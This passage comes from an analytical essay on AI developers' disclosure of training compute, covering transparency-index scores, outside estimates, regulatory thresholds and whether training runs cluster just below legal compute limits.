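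Larkspur may still prefer to say nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion. If the boss announces the choice, the loser will leave, but if each candidate thinks she has a good enough chance, both will stay. Larkspur could benefit from the same kind of uncertainty. Suppose investors and officials both see a 50% chance that its run was large. They worry about different mistakes, so they sensibly set different thresholds. Investors will fund Larkspur if the chance is at least 30%, while officials will investigate only if it is at least 80%. By staying silent, Larkspur gets the money without the investigation. If it said the run was large, officials would investigate, and if it said the run was small, investors would not fund it.

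A company's contracts can also reveal information. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, model a company whose financing contract is visible to both investors and a competitor. They find that in all reasonable equilibria, companies with different private information often choose the same contract, so outsiders can't tell them apart. Their result concerns financing, not public statements, but it suggests a developer might avoid an unusual deal that would reveal too much to rivals, even if it would impress investors.

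### What a private report changes

A private report to a regulator isn't cheap talk if the law attaches consequences to it. Farrell and Gibbons draw the same distinction for corporate taxes. In the 1970s, some American firms kept an accounting method that showed higher profits, presumably to impress the stock market, although a different method would have cut their tax. The report itself cost them money because their tax bill depended directly on the profit they reported, not just on what tax officials believed about it.

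A compute figure in a developer's EU documentation also has direct consequences, including fines if it is misleading. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models in which firms can withhold information but not lie from models of cheap talk, in which they can lie without penalty. The EU documentation falls between the two, since a developer can lie but may be fined for it.

Officials should therefore receive much more exact figures than the public does. Confidentiality helps because it prevents most of the competitive harm from disclosure, but it doesn't by itself make the figures believable. Without penalties or access to records, Larkspur could privately tell officials that its run was small and investors that it was large, and neither would see the conflicting claim. Even with penalties, a developer that wants to avoid a legal threshold has reason to choose the lowest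 defensible count within the Commission's 30% error margin.

The private report should also make developers more willing to publish, because publishing a figure that officials already know won't change their views. Suppose the whole penalty of 0.5 per unit in the earlier example came from officials. Once they have the private report, the net reward for publishing returns to 1. The cutoff then falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the share of developers that publish rises from 20% to 60%. If developers that report to Brussels still publish nothing, the reason is more likely to be rivals or other governments than fear of the Commission.

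Under California's law, by contrast, a transparency report shows only that a model's training compute is above 10^26 FLOP. The result resembles a cheap-talk equilibrium in which developers reveal only which of two ranges they are in, except that legal penalties keep them honest. California's officials could therefore learn more from a published compute figure, so a developer near the threshold still has a regulatory reason not to publish one.

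### What each pressure predicts

The table shows the pattern we should expect if one pressure clearly outweighs the others. Prestige has two rows because some developers want to look big and others want to look efficient. Brackets mark predictions that also apply to another pressure.

| Dominant pressure | Who volunteers a figure | Which way it points | When disclosure changes | How precise it is |
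|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Developers safely below a legal threshold | Low (also export controls, efficiency) | When a threshold is announced, takes effect or moves | Often just an upper limit (also secrecy) |
| Export controls | Chinese developers with lawful or domestic chips | Low, especially for chips (also regulation, efficiency) | When chip rules change, and mainly in China | FLOP may be exact, but hardware is vague or missing |
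| Prestige from size | Developers with the most compute | High | Around fundraising and hiring (also efficiency) | Exact about past capacity, loose about plans |
| Prestige from efficiency | Developers with strong models and small runs | Low (also regulation, export controls) | After a rival's cheap model, or around fundraising (also size) | Exact, and next to test scores |
| Secrecy | Developers with little to protect, such as universities | Neither way | Less as competition grows, more as a model ages | A wide range or nothing (also regulation) |

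A low figure is poor evidence of a developer's motive, because three of the five cases in the table would lead to one. The figure's precision is better evidence, because a developer avoiding regulation gains nothing by being more exact than "below the threshold".

Models far below every legal threshold can help show whether developers withhold compute figures because of regulators or rivals. A developer worried only about regulators has little reason to hide such a model's compute and might be glad to publish it, but one worried about rivals would still withhold the figure if the model used a valuable new method. Timing also helps, because if developers fell silent before lawmakers proposed any compute thresholds, those thresholds can't have been the original reason, though they could later have become a reason to stay silent. If Chinese and American developers became equally secretive after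 a change in the chip rules, competition would explain it better than export controls.

Complete silence is the hardest outcome to interpret. A desire for secrecy alone can produce it, but if publishing has even a modest drawback, so can pressures from investors and officials that nearly cancel out. A developer that publishes some figures and withholds others gives us more evidence, especially if the same audience would have liked to see both.

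## Who publishes compute figures, and how has that changed?

OpenAI and Google used to publish the training compute of their largest language models, but neither has done so for a flagship model since 2022. Most published figures now come from publicly funded projects, companies that release their model weights, and a few small companies that sell to businesses.

### Known compute and disclosed compute

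Epoch AI's database contains more than 3,700 models. Epoch marks a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, drew over 1,000 citations or a million monthly users, mattered historically, or cost over $1 million to develop. Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of how many notable models had their compute disclosed by their developers. Epoch's published totals count models with a known compute value, which can be either the developer's figure or Epoch's own estimate.

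Epoch AI had a training compute figure for 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023, or 63%. Since 2010, the number of models with a known figure had grown by about 18% a year, and the total number by 12%. At those rates, the share would have been about half in 2018 and would reach 69% in 2025. Coverage seems to have improved even as the biggest developers published less, which is possible only if outsiders estimate the missing figures.

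*Misinformation by Omission* (2025) examined what developers disclosed about the energy use and greenhouse gas emissions of 754 notable models from 2010 to early 2025, and found that the industry was disclosing less over time. Energy isn't compute, but someone who knows the energy used and the type of chip can make a fair estimate of the FLOP.

For the largest models, a list that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025 is more useful. It names 33 models that probably took more than 10^25 FLOP and gives the basis for each estimate:

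| Main basis for the estimate | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Total reported by the developer | 1 | Inflection-2 |
| Parameter count and training tokens | 7 | Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B, Pangu Ultra |
| Hardware, training time or cost, sometimes with test scores | 7 | GPT-4, Grok 3, Mistral Large |
| Ratio to a rival's model | 1 | Inflection-2.5 |
| Test scores | 7 | Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 |
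| Related models or the developer's resources | 10 | Claude Opus 4, o3, Veo 3 |

Developers disclosed total training compute, or enough to calculate it, for at most eight of the 33 models (24%). The number may be lower because some of the parameter and token counts may not be official. None of the eight came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which made 19 of the 33 models.

Three of the four Chinese models are among the eight, compared with four of the 26 American ones. Anyone could download three of the 33 models when Epoch made the list. Two of those three, from Meta and Nvidia, are among the eight, compared with six of the other 30. By release date, the eight include one of four models from 2023, five of 17 from 2024 and two of 12 from the first half of 2025. These numbers are too small to show a trend, and the list starts with GPT-4, so it doesn't cover earlier years.

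The start-up Inflection became vaguer about its training compute within months. In November 2023 it gave a figure of 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2. In March 2024 it said only that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, a figure OpenAI had never published. Based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch entered 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 beat Inflection-2 on a range of tests.

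### Scores in the Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Nine questions concern compute: the FLOP of the final training run, R&D compute, the length of the final run, the chips, who provided them, the energy used, the carbon emitted, the water used, and how the company divides its compute among teams. Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each answer, and companies could contest the results.

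| Company and flagship model | Open weights | Compute points out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Yes | 9 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | No | 9 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Yes | 4 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Yes | 2 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes | 2 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Yes | 1 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | No | 1 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | No | 1 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | No | 1 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | No | 0 |
| Midjourney, V7 | No | 0 |
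| Mistral, Medium 3 | No | 0 |
| OpenAI, o3 | No | 0 |

Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI each got their single point for saying they trained on their own chips. Only IBM and Writer gave the compute used for the final training run.

Companies with open weights earned 40% of the available compute points, and the others earned 17%. The gap remains without the two top scorers, IBM and Writer, when the shares fall to 25% and 5%. The type of customer seems to matter even more. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) together earned 58%, against 11% for everyone else. American and Chinese companies both averaged 28%, but IBM and Writer earned most of the American points.

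Outsiders can sometimes estimate a developer's training compute even when its score is low. Meta disclosed using 7.38 million H100-hours to pre-train its Llama 4 models, which is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, assuming 40% utilisation. DeepSeek also didn't receive the point for final-run compute, although anyone could work out the FLOP of V3, the model R1 builds on.

Google gave an unusually detailed explanation for not publishing FLOP figures. It endorses a counting method from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but told the researchers that FLOP and parameter figures "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" when combined with facts about architecture and training data. EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. By Google's reasoning, that would make its compute figures more revealing and give it more reason to withhold them.

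### A real decline, but a smaller one than the scores suggest

The average score across all 100 questions was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. The researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and several companies revealed their FLOP and hardware for the first time. The fall in 2025 was also partly due to method, because Wan and colleagues made the questions stricter and kept only nine unchanged. The number of companies submitting reports also dropped from 14 to seven.

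Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the three averages, so it isn't separate confirmation of the decline.

Better evidence comes from companies that answered the same question differently in successive years. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported training compute of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP and listed 768 A100s and 2,048 Google TPUs. A year later it gave no FLOP figure for its new model and described the hardware as "about 1,500 processors". OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta first reported a number of chips, then a total of chip-hours.

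In its report's chapter on research, Stanford HAI used Epoch's database to count 95 notable models in 2025, of which 87 came from industry and one from academia. Academia's small share matters for disclosure because universities have few trade secrets and usually want others to be able to repeat their work. The developers of 80 of the 95 models didn't release the training code.

The same chapter has an example of how missing disclosures distort a trend. Reported parameter counts appear to have plateaued near one trillion for three years, but the leading companies have stopped reporting theirs. Stanford HAI also writes that US developers have not directly reported their models' training compute in recent years. That is nearly true of the largest models, but IBM and Writer, both US companies, have reported theirs.

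### When did the figures disappear?

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's total training compute as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, and Google's April 2022 paper on PaLM gave about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Both companies stopped publishing such figures within a three-month period in 2023.

| Date | Event | What developers disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Google presents PaLM | FLOP total |
| October 2022 | US restricts chip exports to China | |
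| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Nothing |
| May 2023 | Google releases PaLM 2 | Only that it took more compute than PaLM |
| October 2023 | US executive order sets a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP | |
| July 2024 | Meta releases Llama 3.1 | FLOP total |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order | |
| April 2025 | Meta releases Llama 4 | Chip-hours |
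| August 2025 | EU duties begin to apply | |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | |
| December 2026 | Anthropic comments on its 2026 models | An upper limit for most of them |

Compute thresholds can't have been the direct reason developers began withholding compute figures, because no country had one when OpenAI released GPT-4. The executive order came seven months later. OpenAI may have expected some kind of regulation, but at the time it stressed competition as its reason.

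The export controls came first, so they could have contributed to the secrecy, but they gave an American company no obvious reason to hide its compute. They also didn't stop the Chinese developers they targeted from publishing compute details. More than two years after the controls began, DeepSeek published the figures needed to estimate V3's training FLOP and identified the chips it used.

The release of ChatGPT fits the timing best. It turned language models from research into a mass-market product, and Google soon had a rival product to sell. Even so, the table gives publication dates, and a company may decide what to withhold long before it publishes. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before both ChatGPT and the export controls, and could have decided what to withhold then or as late as the week before release.

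The end of the executive order in January 2025 is a weak test of the regulatory explanation. If companies had withheld compute figures because of the order, some might have resumed publishing them afterwards. There is no sign that any did. But the EU had by then adopted its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the largest developers still had a regulator to consider.

It is harder to say whether the newer laws have changed anything. Wan and colleagues chose their flagship models in May 2025, before the EU duties applied, and saw no effect from the EU's code of practice on how much companies disclosed. They expect the EU AI Act to improve public information about training data, but neither the Act nor SB 53 requires developers to publish compute figures.

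The best evidence on later releases comes from *What Carries Forward?*, which covers only models with downloadable weights. It compares documents for 41 entries (single models or groups of variants) released up to August 2026. Between one release and the next in the same family, developers started meeting a compute criterion six times and stopped meeting one ten times. The comparisons span several years, so they can't isolate the effect of either law, but they show no sign of a recovery in disclosure.

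Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that some developers publish model documentation late or not at all. Google took so long to publish the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers asked about it, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

### Do open weights make secrecy pointless?

Only two of the 41 entries in *What Carries Forward?* met the standard for disclosing the compute of the final run. Some of the other reports gave GPU-hours or a compute budget, but too little detail about the method, or about which training stage the number covered, to earn credit. However, 37 entries, about nine in ten, gave the size of the training data. Since anyone can download these models and count their parameters, outsiders could roughly calculate their compute.

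Open weights, however, reveal only the parameter count in the 6ND formula. The developer still has to disclose the number of training tokens, and some don't. Mistral let researchers download Mistral Large 2 in 2024, so its 123 billion parameters were public, but Epoch had to estimate its compute from the company's cluster, an earlier model and test scores.

OpenAI made a similar choice with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released on 5 August 2025, disclosing its compute fairly well but not the size of its dataset. The model card reports that training took 2.1 million H100-hours, but describes the data only as "trillions of tokens". At 30–50% utilisation, the run took between 2.3 and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. An unknown share of the hours went to reinforcement learning, so the dataset's size can't be reliably calculated from the total compute. Dividing 3 × 10^24 by 6N, where N is the 5.1 billion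 parameters the model uses per token, would give a misleading figure of around 100 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek did the reverse with V4, publishing the number of training tokens but not details of the chips. Both companies disclosed enough for outsiders to estimate the training FLOP, and each withheld the information it had more reason to protect.

OpenAI published a compute figure for gpt-oss, but released GPT-5 two days later with neither chip-hours nor a FLOP figure. The same company released both models under practically the same laws and at practically the same time, so none of those factors can explain the difference. Gpt-oss was less capable, and its weights already revealed its architecture. Rivals could therefore learn little more from its compute figure, whereas they could have learned a good deal from one for GPT-5.

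Developers that release model weights can still become less open about training compute. Meta gave an exact training compute total for Llama 3.1 but only chip-hours for Llama 4, though anyone could download both models. DeepSeek's disclosure score in *What Carries Forward?* also fell over successive releases, from 6 out of 24 to 3.

### Rules, customers and credit

A rule can encourage companies to publish compute figures even if it doesn't require them to. A company that has prepared a careful figure for officials can copy it into a public document with little extra work. Several of Nvidia's recent model cards list cumulative training compute in FLOP beside an estimate of energy use. The EU's documentation form has fields for both, which could be why Nvidia includes them. Nvidia also has a commercial reason, because it makes most of its money from chips, and a rival that learns how much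 compute a good model takes may buy chips from it.

IBM and Writer sell to businesses. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the risk and wants documentation, so IBM advertises its models as trustworthy. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the index. Almost all of its answers followed the format of the sample answers that the researchers had sent out, which suggests that it was trying to score well.

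They also had less to lose, because OpenAI or Google would learn very little from figures as small as theirs. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million: $2 million for the final pre-training run, $4 million for data processing, $2 million for hyperparameter searches (trial runs to choose the training settings), and the rest for post-training and its experiments. Writer estimated $7–8 million for its model, including about $6 million for compute. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, even $6 million buys only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

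Publicly funded projects disclose their compute because they want others to check and reuse their work. The Apertus team explained how it counted its FLOP, and in 2026 it logged GPU-hours for Apertus 1.5. But developers with this aim don't always publish a complete record. Ai2, an American non-profit, met the standard for final-run compute with OLMo 2 but not with OLMo 3, even though OLMo 3 is just as open overall.

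Developers probably publish compute figures more because they want credit than because any rule requires it. Most of the exact figures come from developers who wanted to impress other researchers, business customers or the people compiling an index. Leading companies gain little from this credit. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

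### How far can outsiders' estimates be trusted?

Epoch AI assigns each compute estimate an error class based on how much had to be assumed. An estimate that requires guessing only the utilisation still counts as "confident" (within a factor of 3). For MedBERT, a medical language model, the developers reported the chip and the training time but not the number format, which could change the estimate fourfold. An omission like this can move an estimate into the "likely" class (a factor of 10). The estimate for GPT-4 is "speculative" (a factor of about 30) because the training time and hardware come from secondhand reports.

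For many closed models there isn't even a rumour about hardware, so Epoch works from test scores. It takes models whose compute it knows and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then reads off how much compute would normally produce the closed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. To check the method, Epoch hid the compute of known models and tried to recover it:

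| Model | True FLOP | Estimate | Estimate divided by truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is respectable for a method that uses no information about the training run. But they were too high for all three Chinese models. The method assumes typical efficiency, so it would overestimate compute if these models' developers got more capability from each FLOP than the reference models' developers did.

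The method's curve also goes out of date. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a curve based on models six months older will overestimate a new model's compute by a factor of about 2.4. For this reason, Epoch declined to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others. It also avoids the method for reasoning models such as o1, whose scores depend partly on how much compute they use when answering.

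Anthropic's complaint that people overestimate the compute behind Claude is therefore easy to believe, but it is harder to say which entries are wrong. Epoch's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, based on test scores, is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is at the top of the range implied by Dario Amodei's remark about the model's cost. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch thought 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP was likely and entered 1.5 × 10^26. Anthropic has said that most models took less than 10^26 FLOP, but it was referring to 2026 releases. Opus 4 came out in 2025, so the statement casts doubt on Epoch's entry but doesn't refute it.

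Boasts can also push estimates up. Epoch rates its estimate of Grok 3's training compute, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, as high-precision, but based it on the training time, the available hardware and statements from xAI and Elon Musk. If xAI used part of its cluster for something else, the real total was lower.

If some estimates were too high and others too low, the errors would mostly cancel in a trend drawn through dozens of models, but a shared tendency to guess high would not. It would also distort comparisons between countries. Epoch calculated most of the Chinese entries on its list of 33 from parameters and tokens, and many of the American ones from test scores. If outsiders overestimate the compute of closed American models by a factor of two, they also double the apparent American lead in compute per model. However, Anthropic's statement is evidence about only one company, which may be unusually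 efficient.

### Testing the predictions

The three companies with most of the models above 10^25 FLOP published no compute totals for them, which suggests that a desire to look big is not the main influence on disclosure. The developers of Inflection-2 and Llama 3.1 did publish totals, and each was impressive for its time. The largest companies seem to boast about gigawatts and dollars instead.

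Fear of regulation can't explain why AI21 Labs and Midjourney withheld compute figures, since both were far below the legal thresholds. IBM and Writer were in the same position and published theirs. The total that AI21 Labs published in 2024 was about a seventeenth of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so its next model could have been several times larger and still fallen below the threshold, yet the company stopped giving a figure. Midjourney earned no compute points for an image generator, and Epoch doubted that any image generator had reached 10^25 FLOP by then.

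Export controls should make Chinese developers vague about their hardware while leaving their training FLOP easy to calculate, and the change in DeepSeek's disclosures from V3 to V4 closely fits this pattern. But American companies that had nothing to fear from the controls also became vaguer about their chips in 2025, so competition could explain part of DeepSeek's change.

Developers who want to look efficient would be expected to publish an exact compute figure beside their test scores. The company Engineering did this with EngGPT2, and DeepSeek came close with V3. Anthropic had a much stronger claim to efficiency but gave only an upper limit on its compute.

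If developers withhold compute figures to protect secrets, we would expect published figures to come from those with little to protect. This matches the record better than any other prediction based on secrecy. We would also expect companies to release figures as their models age, but they rarely have. AI21 Labs may be an exception, because the hardware it described in 2024 had trained Jurassic-2, a model from the year before. OpenAI and Google have kept far older figures private. Secrecy would also lead us to expect wide ranges, but these are scarce. Developers who publish a total usually give it to two or three digits, and most of the rest give nothing.

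## Do training runs cluster just below the thresholds?

If compute thresholds change how developers train models or report on them, unusually many models should fall just below the thresholds and unusually few just above, a pattern economists call bunching. Bunching would be better evidence of a regulatory motive than a low figure alone, because the other reasons for a low figure have nothing to do with the exact number in the law. A developer that wants to look efficient gains about as much from reporting 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP as from reporting 9.9 × 10^24, and there is no reason a shortage of chips would stop training runs at 10^25.

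### Who would bother to adjust?

A threshold should only change the plans of developers who are already close to it. Suppose a model's loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is training compute. The exponent is illustrative, but small exponents like this are typical of language models. Cutting a run from 1.1 × 10^25 to 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP then raises the loss by about 0.5%, while cutting one from 5 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP raises it by about 8%. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the small cut sets a developer back about three weeks and the large one almost eleven months.

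A developer can estimate this before it starts, since loss, as Kaplan notes, can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It can also put a price on the cut. Suppose it planned the run at the size where one more dollar of compute would have bought exactly a dollar's worth of lower loss. If the planned run costs P and the developer divides its compute by r, then

net cost of the cut = P × [20(r^0.05 − 1) − (1 − 1/r)]

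The first term is the value of the lost quality (the 20 is 1 divided by 0.05), and the second is the money saved on chips. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $15.3 million.

| Planned run | Reduced run | Value of lost quality | Saved on chips | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 0.99 × 10^25 | $1.61 million | $1.53 million | about $0.1 million |
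| 1.7 × 10^25 | 10^25 | $12.7 million | $9.7 million | about $3 million |
| 5 × 10^25 | 10^25 | $116 million | $56 million | about $61 million |

If the EU's duties cost $3 million, the invented figure used earlier for ten compliance staff, a developer planning a run of up to about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP would benefit from shrinking it to just below the threshold. In California, $3 million is small compared with the cost of a run, so the range ends at about 1.2 × 10^26. The duties would have to cost $30 million for the range to reach 1.7 × 10^26. A company that has already trained a frontier model would avoid only the duties that apply to each new model, so its range should be narrower still.

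### How economists measure bunching

Economists usually test for clustering below a threshold with a histogram. They leave out the bars around the threshold, fit a smooth curve through the others, and use the curve to estimate how many cases would fall in the omitted range without the rule. Then they compare that estimate with the actual count. If there are 20 extra cases just below the threshold and about 20 too few just above it, the same cases probably moved down. The width of the gap above the threshold shows how far they moved, and therefore roughly how much people would give up to escape the rule.

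France is a well-known example, because many of its labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. A firm that would otherwise grow to 52 has a reason to stop at 49. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) combines data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007 with a model of how large firms would grow without the rules. It estimates that the rules had the same effect as a 2.3% tax on labour. They cost the economy 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely, with workers losing most and small firms gaining.

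Unlike anyone studying AI, the French economists had data on a whole population of firms and a unit that is easy to count. At the threshold, one employee more or less changes a firm's size by 2%. Few outside estimates of training compute are nearly that precise.

### A smaller run or a smaller number?

Even perfect bunching below a threshold wouldn't show whether developers had limited their training compute or under-reported it. A French firm that reports 49 employees, just below a regulatory threshold, may have stopped hiring, or it may employ 52 people and leave three off the form. Both firms would appear at 49 in a histogram of reported sizes.

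Training compute could cluster just below a threshold for several reasons. A developer could stop a run early, generate more of its training data in a way the rules don't count, or choose the lowest defensible estimate. The European Commission allows a 30% error margin, so a true total of almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP can be reported as just under 10^25. Over much of the range where cutting compute to get below the threshold would be worthwhile, a developer could therefore report a lower estimate instead. Published figures could also cluster there because developers just below a threshold may be the most willing to publish.

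Telling these apart requires a second measurement that the developer didn't choose. The parameter count works for an open-weight model, but a closed model would require chip logs or cloud bills. Test scores don't help, because an undisclosed 10% increase in compute would lower a model's loss by only about 0.5%, and ordinary differences in training data easily have a larger effect.

### The models around 10^25

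In April 2025, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI had 33 on its list a few months later and gave a numerical estimate for 25 of them:

| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Models |
|---|---|
| 1.0–1.2 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 1.3–1.9 × 10^25 | 3 |
| 2.0–4.9 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 5.0–9.9 × 10^25 | 4 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 |

The first row contains six models, while an even spread (on a scale where each tenfold increase takes up the same width) would put only about two there. If developers were avoiding the European threshold, the row should be nearly empty. One of the six, Inflection-2.5, is there only by assumption, but removing it would still leave five.

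Epoch's list starts at the 10^25 threshold, so it can't show whether models cluster just below it. Epoch also gives no totals for another 22 models that are probably below 10^25 but might not be. A better way to compare the two sides is to look only at models within a factor of about 1.6 of the threshold for which the developer disclosed total compute or parameter and token counts are available.

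| Model | Training FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens |
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10^24 | Developers' total |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens |
| Meta Movie Gen | Slightly under 10^25 | Reported, according to Epoch AI |
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Developer's total |
| Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
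| Aramco Metabrain AI | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
| GLM-4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |

Five runs are below the threshold and four are at or above it, so there is no obvious cluster. These are only the runs that happen to be documented, so the near-even split isn't evidence that no developer keeps runs just below the threshold.

Two of the models deserve a closer look. Movie Gen is a video generator, and Kumar and Manning thought it unclear whether the EU's rules for general-purpose models would cover such systems at all. Meta had also announced Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP only about three months earlier, so it was hardly shy about the threshold. (Epoch's "slightly under" may also be loose. It describes Llama 3 70B as "just under" the line too, and that model is 37% below it.)

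V4-Pro looks more suspicious because its estimated compute is 3% below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But that estimate comes from the 6ND formula, which gave a result about 7% below the developers' own total for Apertus. An error of that size would put V4-Pro at 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, and reinforcement learning would add more, so a full count could easily exceed the threshold. DeepSeek also published the numbers needed to work this out, which would be a strange choice for a company trying to stay under a legal limit.

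Llama 3.1 is the best single piece of evidence against widespread avoidance of the European threshold. Meta disclosed the model's total training compute in the weeks before the AI Act entered into force. To get below 10^25, Meta would have had to cut almost three-quarters of that compute, which would have raised the model's loss by about 7% under the same illustrative scaling law. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B was closer to the threshold, at 1.8 × 10^25, and Nvidia still disclosed its size and training data.

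However, most of these models came out too early to test the law's effect properly. Inflection-2 came out the month before EU negotiators reached a deal on the Act, and only Apertus and V4-Pro came out after the duties began in August 2025. Kumar and Manning noted that the Act might not apply to models already on the market by then. A developer in early 2025 therefore had more reason to release a model sooner than to reduce its training compute.

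### The models around 10^26

There is even less evidence at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI considered Grok 3, released in February 2025, the first model in its data to exceed it. The mid-2025 list adds Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The highest figure based on a developer's total, or on parameters and tokens, is 5.2 × 10^25, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training at the time.

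Kumar and Manning counted two models above 10^26 in April 2025, before Opus 4 came out. On the later Epoch list, Grok 3 is the only model from that period with a figure above that threshold. The other probably fell below it because somebody revised an estimate.

Another possible test is to compare forecasts with the number of models actually released. In May 2025 Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, and Kumar and Manning projected 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. Both forecasts extrapolated earlier trends, and Kumar and Manning warned that theirs could be too high if the rules made covered models less attractive to release. A large shortfall might then be a sign that developers were avoiding the thresholds. But Epoch's scenarios for the start of 2027 ranged from about 10 models to about 80, and a shortfall could just as well mean that developers had learned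 to do more with less compute.

### What would a good test need?

Kumar and Manning expected 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. They also found that groups of models ten times as large used 8 to 12.6 times as much compute in total, which implies roughly the same number of models in each tenfold range. If 15 models a year were spread evenly across such a range, and every developer published an exact total, we would still expect to see only 0.7 models a year within 10% below any given threshold.

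In Europe, a $3 million regulatory burden would make it worthwhile to stay below the threshold for models that would otherwise use between 10^25 and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. About 3.5 models a year should fall in that range. If all of them moved down, the band just below the threshold would hold about four models a year instead of 0.7, and one or two years of exact compute data would be enough to detect the change. In California, the expected increase is from 0.7 to 1.9, which could take several years to distinguish from chance.

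Estimates of training compute are too imprecise for this test. Even Epoch's "confident" entries have only a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the true value. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model that really took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP has about a 6% chance of an estimate between 9 × 10^24 and the legal threshold of 10^25, and a 47% chance of an estimate above the threshold. So even if twenty developers had all deliberately stopped at 9.5 × 10^24, the database would show only about one of their models just below the threshold and about nine above it.

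Rounding can also hide which side of a threshold a training run falls on. A developer that reports 10^25 FLOP to one significant digit could have used anything from 9.5 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25. Epoch counts each training run once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a single entry, and a model that crossed a threshold through later fine-tuning might not be recorded as crossing it.

The Commission is in a much better position to check for clustering, because it can get compute figures to two significant digits for models on both sides of the threshold. Officials could compare the number of models just under 10^25 with the number just under 10^24, which no major law uses as a threshold. Clusters below both would suggest that developers simply like round numbers. Officials would still be relying on developers' own figures, with their 30% margin of error.

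Lawmakers could also make bunching harder. Kumar and Manning discuss thresholds that cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. A developer can't easily aim just below such a threshold, because it would need to know how much compute its biggest rival had used.

### The 2026 Claude models

Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP is the nearest thing to a reported cluster below the American threshold. It is weak evidence of bunching, because many of those models took considerably less. A developer that was only avoiding the threshold would sacrifice quality needlessly by stopping far below it. Vladimir Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 models, in the thread that backslashN started, works out at 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If that's right, Anthropic could have used 35% more compute and still stayed under the threshold.

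A careful developer might, however, leave room for later training. California counts that training toward a model's total, and Nesov thinks that Anthropic keeps training its existing base models, so the company might start each one well below the threshold. We should therefore look at the last version built on each base, and at whether Anthropic started again from scratch just before the total reached 10^26 FLOP. Nesov suspects that it started again with Opus 5.5 because better training methods had become available. He also guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If that guess is right, Anthropic was willing to go well over the threshold when it wanted a bigger model. This account of Anthropic's training is one forecaster's reconstruction, though a fairly detailed one.

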